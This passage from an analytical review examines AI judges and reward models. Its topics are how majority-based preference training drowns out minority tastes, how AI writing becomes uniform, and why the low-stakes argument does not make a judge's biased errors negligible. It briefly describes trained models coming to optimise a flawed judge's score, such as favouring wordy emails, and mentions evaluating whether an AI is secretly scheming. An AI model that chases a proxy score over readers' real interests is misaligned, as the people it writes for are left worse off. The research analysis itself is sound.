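Reply B now gets the highest score, although 60% of readers still prefer A. The fitted scores predict that 58% of readers prefer B to A. A reward model therefore doesn't reliably give the highest score to the reply most readers prefer, and which reply scores highest can depend on which others are in the dataset. Raters could exploit this. If the 60 concise readers pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences for this reason, though a crowd rater with no stake in the chatbot probably wouldn't bother.

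Votes also leave out how much each reader cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most customers gain slightly, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

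The same can happen with tone. Suppose the concise readers would give the concise reply 6 points out of 10 and the warm one 5, while the warm readers would give them 1 and 8. The warm reply has the higher average (6.2 against 4.0) but loses the vote. Now suppose the concise readers would give the concise reply 9 and the warm one 2, while the warm readers would give them 5 and 6. The concise reply now has the higher average (7.4 against 3.6), but every reader votes as before. No method can distinguish these two cases using only the votes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone cannot, in general, recover the ranking by average value.

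They also proved that the reward model does rank replies by average value if readers' differences amount to random noise that affects every reply in the same way. This condition roughly holds when different readers are in the minority from item to item, but it fails when a stable group feels strongly about one kind of reply.

Asking for ratings instead of votes would capture some of this intensity, if one reader's 8 means about the same as another's. But it isn't obvious that people with stronger feelings should count for more, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer can at least measure the loss. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) suggests tracking "minority regret", how much worse off a group is than it would be with a model fitted to its own preferences. With the first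 set of points above, each reader who prefers warmth loses 7 points if the chatbot is always concise, and each reader who prefers concision loses 1 if it is always warm.

### Twenty-five opinions on each reply

Most preference datasets have too few votes per item to show how opinion divides. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more for Infinity-Chat, a dataset of people's open-ended requests to a chatbot. For 50 of the requests, 25 people rated each of 15 replies from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of replies, giving 31,250 labels in all. Opinion on the pairs was often divided, sometimes almost evenly across all the options.

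The researchers then compared the average human opinion with scores from AI judges and reward models. These are the rank correlations for GPT-4o, with a prompt asking about overall quality, and for the reward model that matched people best:

| Replies compared | GPT-4o | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, all 750 replies | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Ratings, 598 replies with similar human scores | 0.28 | 0.35 |
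| Ratings, most disputed 16% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Comparisons, all 500 pairs | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons, 300 pairs that people found most alike | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Comparisons, 325 most disputed pairs | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Jiang and colleagues found weaker correlations between model and human judgments on replies that are about equally good or that divide opinion. They conclude that models are less well calibrated to people on these replies, but the weaker correlations don't show that the models judged them any worse.

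Any rater's correlation drops when the differences to be detected get smaller. To get the 598 similar replies, the researchers removed the fifth of replies with the most extreme average ratings. If the averages followed a bell curve, this would cut their spread by about a third, and an equally good judge's correlation would fall from 0.43 to about 0.30. GPT-4o's fell to 0.28, so this rough calculation suggests that the narrower range explains nearly all of the drop.

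Luck also plays a large part in which reply wins a disputed pair, because a pair counts as disputed when the votes split almost evenly. If 55% of all readers prefer one reply, a panel of 25 will still favour the other about 31% of the time. Some of the other subsets are also tiny. GPT-4o's correlation was slightly negative on the most disputed 2% of replies, but that subset contains only 15.

A human baseline would show how much of the drop is due to the judges. One way to get it would be to compare one of the 25 raters with the average of the other 24 and see how far the correlation falls on the same subsets. Jiang and colleagues' main analysis doesn't include this comparison. Their judges are also old by now. The version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, and the other judge, Prometheus, is an older open model.

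### How people do on disputed items

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people at different levels of human disagreement. In one logic dataset, five people had decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the 58% of items where all five agreed, agreement among people was 1 by definition (on Krippendorff's alpha), and Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with them was 0.83. On the most disputed 16%, agreement among people fell to 0.04, while the model's agreement with the majority was 0.37. The pattern was similar across questions of logic, ratings of news summaries and preferences between chatbot replies.

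Much of the model's apparent advantage over people on questions where people disagree comes from how agreement is calculated. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, they agree with each other 0% of the time, while any third answer, even a coin toss, matches one of them. Matching a majority label is also easier than matching one person.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison fairer by scoring people the same way as the judge. The researchers held out each rater in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the rest. Their texts include 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change to a program. Six people had scored, from 0 to 4, how well each message explains the reason for the change, and their scores differed by at least two points on half of the messages.

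| Agreement with the panel (alpha) | All 400 messages | 200 most disputed |
|---|---|---|
| One held-out person | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The held-out person's agreement fell by 0.21 on the disputed messages, more than any model's, and none of the four models differed significantly from the person on those messages. Over all 400 messages, the three newer models' agreement was significantly lower than the person's, mainly because they did worse on messages where people largely agreed.

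He and colleagues also checked whether choosing items by disagreement can by itself make a judge look good. On a set of code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to match the panel much better than people did when the panel was divided. The researchers then put a human rater in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The human "judge" had an even larger lead than GPT-4-turbo had on the same summaries, so being left out of the selection was enough to produce the advantage.

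These notes describe software changes, and judging how well they explain those changes depends less on taste than judging the warmth of an email. Still, people also agree less on disputed items, so the lower correlations in Infinity-Chat are weak evidence of a fault specific to AI judges. The correlations also don't show whether judges reflect minority preferences. A judge that matched the average rating perfectly would still ignore the 40 readers who like warm replies, because the average favours the other 60.

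### Who is in the minority?

Disagreement between raters doesn't always mean that someone's preference is overruled, because a rater who would have called a tie loses little when one answer is chosen. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports an experiment in which six people compared 120 pairs of answers. Among the five whose verdicts the researchers kept, 63% of the disagreements were between a rater who called a tie and one who picked an answer. When two raters both picked an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

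The researchers excluded the sixth rater, who agreed with the others less (0.49) than they agreed with each other (0.56). That rater may have been careless or had different taste, and 120 verdicts are too few to tell which. Excluding unusual raters is a reasonable way to remove bad work, but if the rater did have different taste, the exclusion removed the preferences of one rater in six before the data reached any AI judge.

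The news summaries discussed earlier show that an overlooked group can be consistent. An AI judge's scores followed the experts' ratings and had almost no relation to the crowd's, even though the crowd raters agreed with each other. Narayanan adds that the usual checks would not have revealed the problem. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating (where 1 means no noise) was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, so either panel would have looked like a sound standard by itself, and a developer with only the experts' ratings would have had no sign that the crowd disagreed.

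To find such a group, researchers need a dataset in which two known groups rated the same texts and each group's ratings were kept separate. Narayanan examined 13 datasets and similar resources for validating judges and found that few meet this requirement. Developers also disclose little about the raters they hire. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis showing that developers virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training for major models after 2022.

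This makes it hard to say how readers of a particular culture, dialect, age or disability fare. Someone who uses a screen reader may dislike the nested lists that sighted raters find convenient, and a two-line request might seem rude where people expect a greeting first. Anonymous votes can't show whether either preference is repeatedly outvoted, but tests that compare groups can. The one described earlier found possible weaknesses among Latinx raters, though it concerned the safety of conversations rather than style.

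Small groups may have no say at all. If 5% of readers share a preference and four raters judge each pair, as in the MultiPref dataset, 81% of pairs will have no rater from that group. Even with 25 raters, 28% of pairs will have none. Xu and colleagues recommend using methods from opinion surveys, such as recruiting by quota and weighting answers to match the population. This would give the group its proper 5% of the votes, which is fairer than none, but the other 95% would still outvote it.

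### Can a judge tell when readers will disagree?

A judge that could predict a 60/40 split among raters could report it instead of naming one winner. The most obvious way to predict the split is to ask the judge the same question many times and see how often its answer changes, but Elangovan and colleagues' data suggest that this works badly. They had Claude 3 Sonnet answer each logic question 20 times, at a setting meant to make its answers vary. Its agreement with itself fell only from 0.97 on the items where all five people agreed to 0.93 on the most disputed ones, while agreement among people fell from 1 to 0.04.

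Letting the model express doubt may work better. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models and three human annotators could answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" instead of choosing between two sides. For most models, the most common mismatch was the model choosing this option when a person took a side. The models also tended to choose it on the same dimensions of legal philosophy as people did. This is encouraging, but it is easier to know which broad topics are contentious than which pairs of emails readers will disagree about. An answer of "Hard to Say" also doesn't show how many people would take each side.

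Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to forecast a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one, and the model was not given labels showing which votes were which. The text of the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness votes alone, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness votes alone, and 53% when it was trained on both. The drop showed that something besides the text was affecting the votes. But these raters had received different instructions, and a difference in taste may be harder to detect.

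None of these experiments shows whether current models can predict how readers will divide over tone or style. A researcher could test this directly with Infinity-Chat by having an AI judge predict how many of the 25 raters preferred each reply, then comparing its predictions with the real counts. A judge that does no better than a fixed guess, such as 15 to 10 for every pair, shouldn't be trusted to identify which of its verdicts are contentious.

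### Human panels also outvote minorities

The objection that human panels also average away minority preferences is largely correct. Researchers took majority votes and discarded unusual raters long before AI judges existed, and the Borda count result describes reward models trained on human votes. A developer who replaces an AI judge with paid raters and trains a chatbot on their ratings will still get a concise chatbot.

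The choice does matter when the verdicts decide which replies to keep as training examples. Suppose a developer has many pairs of one concise and one warm reply, and keeps the winner of each. With 60 concise readers and 40 warm ones, the share of warm replies that survive depends on who decides:

| Who picks the winner | Warm replies among those kept |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen reader | 40% |
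| Majority of 3 readers | 35% |
| Majority of 25 readers | 15% |
| AI judge that always follows the majority | 0% |

When a different person decides each time, some of the minority's preferences get through by chance. An AI judge that follows the majority behaves like an infinitely large panel. It agrees with a random reader most often, which makes it the best judge in the table by the usual measures, but it is also the only one that removes warm replies entirely. A real AI judge makes mistakes, so a few warm replies would probably survive by accident.

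Human ratings can be re-examined for disagreement if the individual scores are kept. HelpSteer2 first released only average scores and later added the individual ratings, which let other researchers see how often raters had disagreed. An AI judge's verdict can't be re-examined this way because it isn't compiled from individual people's ratings.

For cases that require a single decision, Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but also publish the dissenting opinions. An AI judge could do something similar with little extra work, for example by picking the two-line email and noting that some readers would find it curt.

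## Do AI judges make writing more alike?

If an AI judge that always sides with the majority picks which emails to keep as training examples, it will discard the warm ones that only a minority prefers, and a model trained on the rest will write with less variety than people do. But blaming AI judges for the sameness of AI writing requires evidence that language models write alike, that preference training makes them do so, and that the judge is responsible, rather than human raters' taste or the examples a model imitates. There is good evidence that models write alike and that training narrows their range. However, preference training explains only part of the lost variety, and there is very little evidence that the judge in particular is responsible.

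### How alike are the texts?

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models from different developers five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the 20,000 stories and the name Elias in 26.5%, and 88% contained at least one of 11 words. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 recent English novels. The 11 words were about as rare in amateur stories on r/WritingPrompts as in the novels. The human writers weren't answering the same bare requests, and people told only to write a story might have their own stock settings, though it seems unlikely that half of them would choose a lighthouse.

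Jiang and colleagues tested a wider range of requests, having each model write 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat. Software converted each reply into numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between replies from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for the closest match. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while replies to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Two versions of the model Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The researchers also reported that metaphors about time from 25 models formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

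Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results using replies from 43 of the original study's models. They had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. The river appeared in 90% of replies, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%, followed by dozens of rarer comparisons. The replies therefore had one dominant metaphor and a long tail, not two clusters. This hardly makes the models look more original, but it does show that they already produce alternatives without special prompting. Time was also an unusually favourable topic for finding similarity. In a new test of 15 models on 12 topics, each model's own metaphors were most alike when the topic was time.

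The re-analysis also found the comparison with unrelated requests too easy to beat. A blurb for an invented religion and an answer about oxygen levels will differ no matter who writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same register, but high similarity was still two to three times as common as different ideas would produce. (Jiang and colleagues' paper now describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.)

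Neither team reports a comparison with human writers. People have called time a river since Heraclitus, so many human writers might use the same metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but didn't use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. There is strong evidence that models vary less than people in the names and settings they choose for stories, but none yet for the ideas in these open-ended replies.

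### How a taste for predictable text could narrow a model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the similarity of AI writing to human preference data. They argue that people slightly prefer familiar text, which is easier to process, and that training magnifies this preference.

Let π_ref(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives reply *y* to request *x*. The researchers assume that the reward learned from raters is the reply's true quality plus a bonus for predictability:

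r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

The weight α is the size of the bonus. (The full version has a noise term, which cancels out.) If β is again the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best trade-off multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The bonus contributes a factor of π_ref^(α/β), so the trained model's probabilities are

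π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a model has two equally good openings for a story and uses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, then γ = 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, which rescale to about 0.77 and 0.23. Without the bonus, γ would be 1 and the split would stay at 60/40. An advantage of only 0.08 points of reward for the less predictable opening would cancel the bonus, so the bonus matters most when the alternatives are about equally good, as they often are in creative writing.

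To check whether raters give such a bonus, the researchers compared helpfulness scores within 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had scored as equally correct. The more predictable reply tended to get the higher score, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model measured predictability. A reply that was one standard deviation more predictable had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher score.

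These values of α must be converted before they are used in the formula for γ, because they apply to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For replies of 100 tokens, 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of 0.0057. With β = 0.1, γ would then be only about 1.06, which would barely change the split between the two openings. But replies often differ much more in predictability than those openings do. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of two kinds of reply, equally good but one standard deviation apart in predictability. Training at β = 0.1 raises the 1.42 odds to the tenth power, which is about 33, so 97% of the trained model's replies would be of the more predictable kind.

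The more predictable of two equally correct replies may be clearer or better organised, and the estimate of α would count that advantage as bias. When Nik Khah and Bahreini read stories blind, they too mostly preferred the predictable ones. Some of the narrowing may therefore be a side effect of a reasonable preference for competent prose.

### Which stage of training removes the variety?

Imitating example answers, which comes before preference training, can reduce variety without any rater or judge. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss at each stage in Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2. They generated 16 replies per request on 15 tasks and calculated how far apart the replies were in meaning. These are the changes as percentages of the starting model's variety:

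| Stage | Reasoning version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preferences | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

The reasoning version lost variety when it imitated answers from just two other models. The chat version started from a copy that had already been through this stage, then regained a median of 40% of the lost variety by imitating a broader set of examples.

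For short stories, the effective number of different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both versions. The vocabulary became more varied at the same time, so the models were using different words for much the same content. An AI judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the starting model's more than 97% of the time. Some of an untrained model's variety comes from incoherent stories, and losing those does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues could separate this harmless loss from real narrowing only where answers can be checked, which rules out stories. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained in a test of following instructions and 38% in a programming test.

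Other experiments on imitation seem to conflict. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that more training examples made stories less varied. Larger models were more varied than smaller ones before training but less varied afterwards. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that more examples brought models closer to human variety. They trained four models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before training, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, in three of the four models. Training on enough human answers brought the ratio close to 1 in all four. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and also moved towards the human level.

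The examples probably explain the difference. When a model imitates examples, its output moves closer to their level of variety. Thousands of survey respondents disagree with one another, while polished chatbot answers tend to repeat the same few approaches.

The lighthouse stories suggest that preference data also plays a part. Hamilton and Mimno searched the data used in Olmo 3's training after its initial phase. They found at least one of the 11 words in 3.0% of the stories used for imitation, 8.0% of those used for preference training and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories contained any of the words, far too few for simple copying to explain the lighthouses. However, the researchers counted only the winning story in each preference pair. If the losing stories had just as many lighthouses, the pairs would not have favoured them.

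### What can be blamed on the judge?

An AI judge can't have directly removed the variety that Olmo 3's reasoning version lost while imitating examples. It might have done so indirectly, if AI judges had already made the two models that wrote those examples less varied. The chat version gives more reason to suspect an AI judge, because its preference data included pairs judged by a GPT model. It lost 23% of its original variety during preference training, compared with 4% for the reasoning version. But the reasoning version had little variety left to lose by then, and the two preference datasets differed in other ways.

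*Verbalized Sampling* roughly compares human and AI preferences for predictable text. It counts how often an untrained model gave the winning text in a preference dataset a higher probability than the losing one. Across five such models, the figure was 57.5% to 60.2% when GPT-4 had picked the winners, 56.2% to 60.8% when people had rated chatbot replies in HelpSteer2, and 51.6% to 56.4% when people had chosen between summaries. GPT-4 therefore favoured predictable text about as much as the HelpSteer2 raters did, and somewhat more than the people judging summaries. The texts differed between datasets, so these results don't settle whether GPT-4 or people had the stronger preference.

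Results for later judges are mixed. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training barely shifted a judge's taste towards predictable stories, while the Llama judge in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* strongly favoured AI stories that readers found about as good as human ones. If a developer used that judge to filter a collection of human and AI stories, the human stories would be removed first. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites research that found substantially more variety across collections of human work than across collections of model work, so the filtered set would probably be more uniform.

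A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same pairs of texts, with people picking the better text in each pair for one copy and an AI judge picking for the other. Researchers would compare how varied the two copies' writing is. None of these experiments did this, so the AI judge's own effect on variety remains unknown.

A simpler problem is that any judge, human or AI, that sees one text or one pair at a time can't tell that the model has written the same story before, so the thousandth story about a lighthouse keeper scores as well as the first. Crowd raters who each see a handful of stories wouldn't notice the repetition either, though an editor reading all of them would.

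### Rewarding variety

One remedy is to show the judge several texts together. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained two small models to write a group of stories for each prompt, and an AI judge labelled each story's genre, style and tone. Stories scored higher if the labels were spread evenly across the group. With nine genres and nine stories, for example, each story would get full marks for genre if all the genres differed. If five were fantasy, those five would get half marks, and if all nine were fantasy, every story would get zero. The reward also encouraged different names. A story had to pass a quality threshold before any of this counted, so the model couldn't gain from variety alone. On average, measures of diversity were more than 9% higher than with other methods, with no loss of overall quality. An AI judge can therefore make a model's writing more varied if the developer uses it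 to reward variety.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other training methods, such as DivPO, which selects replies that are both good and rare, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Judging variety is partly a matter of taste, but *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports a small check with 18 prompts in which people and an AI judge mostly agreed on which model's replies were more varied.

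Springer and colleagues' method protects variety without a judge, but it has to start when the model is first trained. The model learns to write a short description of a text's topic and content before the text itself. Later, when it is trained to imitate good answers, it learns how to write from a description, but the kinds of descriptions it tends to produce stay the same. The loss of variety with this method was up to six times smaller than with ordinary imitation.

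Users can also get more variety from a finished model. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for five jokes about coffee along with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke five times. Human raters scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Five texts | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
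| Five texts with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for five at once. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested a different task, listing answers to simple questions, and found that adding probabilities was no better overall than just asking for many answers. Springer and colleagues also got more varied stories by asking for several at once, but the untrained models still produced more kinds of stories.

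Banning overused words works less well. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found that banning names like Elara and Elias led models to overuse other names, many of them invented. Keeping a count across stories worked better. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names and proposed several sets of names, and a program favoured the sets that had come up least often. The chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. This method changes only the names, so the characters and plots could still be alike.

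### People who write with AI

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises the best-known experiment on human writers, by Doshi and Hauser (2024). Writers who could see a model's story ideas wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the ideas, even though the collection became less varied. The review also describes similar results from Padmakumar and He for argumentative essays, and from Anderson and colleagues for brainstorming.

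In all these experiments, the AI supplied ideas or text. Writers who draw on the same source will probably converge somewhat, and this doesn't show that their own habits have changed. A newer experiment with students, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), suggests that habits may not change much. Students with access to AI handed in essays with detectable AI text. The effects on length, readability and variety of vocabulary were small and not statistically significant, and the traces of AI had disappeared from the essays that the students later wrote without it. However, those measures are weak evidence of whether students made the same arguments, since Olmo 3's stories became more alike even as its vocabulary became more varied.

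There is much less evidence on what happens when AI only scores or comments on people's writing. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people wrote captions for images, expecting either a person or ChatGPT to evaluate them. ChatGPT scored the captions an average of 6.32 out of 9 when the writers expected a person and 6.05 when they expected ChatGPT. Expecting an AI judge apparently made people write slightly worse, even as scored by ChatGPT, but that doesn't necessarily mean their captions were more alike. Participants could also paste in text from elsewhere, so some of them may have had outside help.

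The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* describes a larger project on how people present themselves, with twelve studies and over 13,000 participants. People who knew that AI was assessing them emphasised analytical thinking over intuition. This might make applicants sound more alike, but only if the intuitive ones changed more than the analytical ones, since an equal shift would not reduce the differences between them.

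In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial with 354 economics students, some teaching assistants received AI suggestions while commenting on essays. Their students produced better revisions, especially when the assistants adopted more of the suggestions. The reported gain is in quality, so it is unclear whether the essays also became more alike. Some convergence would be welcome in essays like these if it meant that more students got the economics right.

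AI feedback could still plausibly make people write alike, because one popular AI judge would push all the students who used it toward the same style, whereas teachers' tastes vary. Researchers could test this by giving one group of writers comments from a single AI judge and another group comments from many teachers, then measuring how similar the revised drafts are within each group.

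## Do low stakes on each item make errors tolerable?

The usual argument for tolerating AI judges' mistakes is that each one does little harm. If a judge wrongly prefers the ninety-word email, the landlord spends a few more seconds reading, and the tenant can see both versions and send the other one. A human adviser might have made the same choice, since even the experts who compared MT-Bench conversations disagreed with each other about a third of the time. AI verdicts are also cheap enough that a developer can collect many and let random mistakes cancel out. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) puts the price of 1,000 verdicts at about $12 for GPT-6 and 4 cents for JEV, a judge that returns a decision without written reasons.

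Researchers who accept a version of this argument usually attach conditions. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes a common practice of checking a judge against people once and then relying on it alone. Kim says this "may be adequate for low-stakes benchmarking" but not for clinical monitoring or mental health audits, where an undetected error can hurt someone.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat how subjective a task is and how hard its result is to check as separate from how much harm a failure would do and whether that harm could be undone. They would control sending an email more strictly than drafting one, because a sent email can't be unsent. They would give AI agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks with reversible effects. But they think highly subjective tasks, such as designing a logo,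 typically need a person to say what is wanted and give repeated feedback. Judging an email's tone is low-stakes and subjective, so their framework gives reasons both for light oversight and for keeping a person involved.

Judging prose is less worrying than some other work that is hard to check, because each error does less harm. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. It focuses on assessments of whether a new AI system is secretly scheming, where one overconfident answer could do enormous damage. There are no clear criteria for the friendliness of an email either, but one wrong answer about it does almost no harm.

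### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined stakes as low when no small group of decisions matters much by itself. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

In the formal version, a system makes a series of decisions, and the value of each possible output is the expected value of the future if the system gives that output and then behaves ideally. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves ideally, to the order of

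ρk√T

- ρ (rho) is the largest difference in value that a single decision can make.
- k is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. The system can learn from everything up to one decision in time for the decision k steps later.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The total loss grows more and more slowly as the number of decisions, T, increases, so the average loss per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks. With ρ = 1 and k = 10, it falls from about 0.1 after 10,000 decisions to 0.01 after a million, ignoring constant factors. If users suddenly start asking for a new kind of email, the chatbot may write it badly for a while, but retraining corrects this before the losses add up to much.

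The bound comes from online learning theory, where it holds for a class of simple problems called convex problems. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, and Christiano has no proof for that case. He expects a similar bound to hold because anything that makes good behaviour hard to learn would also limit the ideal system used for comparison.

### When the judge supplies the objective

Christiano's argument assumes that the developer can compute the true value of every output. He wanted a setting where the main remaining problem was finding a good objective, which he still expected to be hard. An AI judge of writing, tone and helpfulness is a proposed solution to that problem. The bound assumes the judge makes no errors, so it can't be used to show that a judge's errors are harmless.

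If the judge supplies the objective, retraining makes the system better at getting high scores from the judge. Suppose the judge overrates wordy emails, and retraining settles on replies each worth 0.05 less to the reader than the best available reply. The average loss is then about 0.15 after 10,000 decisions and 0.06 after a million, and it never falls below 0.05.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a system that learns from K rounds of comparisons judged by M sources, which may be people or AI judges. Each source's chance of preferring one output can differ from an ideal rater's, and ω (omega) limits the total of these differences over all the rounds. They prove that their method keeps the total loss to the order of √(K/M) + ω and that, in the worst case, no method can get below the larger of the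 two terms.

Suppose each judge's probabilities are off by 0.01 in every round, so ω is 0.01K. After a million rounds, the first term is 1,000 with one judge and 100 with a hundred judges, while the second is 10,000 in both cases. More judges reduce the loss from chance but not the loss from bias. With a single judge, the bias term exceeds the chance term after 10,000 rounds.

Ignoring the bias can greatly increase the loss. With one source, 10,000 rounds and an ω of 100, the method of Shi and colleagues loses about 200. They construct a case in which a method that treats the verdicts as unbiased loses about 10,000, or one unit per round. These are worst cases, and an error of 0.01 that never changes which email is chosen might cause no loss. But they disprove the general claim that enough retraining makes a judge's errors negligible.

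### Harm in many small steps

Christiano warned that a low-stakes world can still be dangerous. He imagined a society with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. He wrote that the situation could deteriorate step by step if people couldn't understand what AI systems were doing.

Unlike in his example, people can understand each piece of prose. Anyone can read one of the lighthouse stories and decide whether it is good, but only someone who reads many of them will notice the repetition.

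In a reply to Christiano's post, Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, liked the low-stakes setting because the objective only has to be good enough on the examples that come up in training. This helps the case for AI judges, since a judge that handles ordinary emails doesn't need to handle every strange text somebody could invent. Another reader replied that this only moves the difficulty, because the training signal now has to be right about each new kind of example. When a judge is used in training, new kinds keep appearing because the model learns to write whatever scores well.

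Shah also noted that the setting seems to include cases where a system gradually changes its designers' preferences. If readers get used to wordy emails, their later ratings will agree with the judge more often, and the judge's measured error will fall even though the emails haven't improved by the original standard. It's debatable whether this counts as harm, since people's tastes change for many reasons.

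The reader who thought the difficulty had only moved also wondered whether assuming low stakes might favour training methods that raise them. Christiano answered a similar worry by saying that the assumption covers the problem in the world, and that developers have to deal with any high stakes their own algorithms introduce. By this standard, the stakes of a verdict depend on how it is used as well as on the text. Choosing the wrong email for one tenant is a low-stakes mistake, but the stakes may be high if the same preference is built into a chatbot that writes for millions of people.

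(One later commenter was more optimistic, and thought that existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes version of the alignment problem. That comment was about AI behaviour in general, not about whose taste a judge should follow.)

### What averaging removes

Suppose that each of a judge's errors has two parts, one shared by all its verdicts and one specific to the text. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of a single error, and *r* the share of its variance that comes from the shared part, which is also the correlation between any two errors. Averaging *n* verdicts divides the variance of the specific part by *n* and leaves the shared part alone, so the variance of the average error is

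σ²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The square root of this gives the typical error that remains in the average:

| Correlation between errors | 100 verdicts | 10,000 verdicts | 1,000,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ | 0.01σ | 0.001σ |
| 0.01 | 0.14σ | 0.10σ | 0.10σ |
| 0.1 | 0.33σ | 0.32σ | 0.32σ |

If the errors in any two scores have a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 scores are about as informative as ten independent ones, and collecting another 990,000 adds almost nothing. When a single score is typically off by 2 points out of 10, the average of those 10,000 is typically off by about 0.63 points, compared with 0.02 if the errors were independent. *CyclicJudge* (2026) notes that competing models on current leaderboards are often less than half a point apart.

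Some shared errors do no harm in a comparison. For example, a judge that scores every text one point too high leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors do harm when they favour some writers over others, as a preference for length does.

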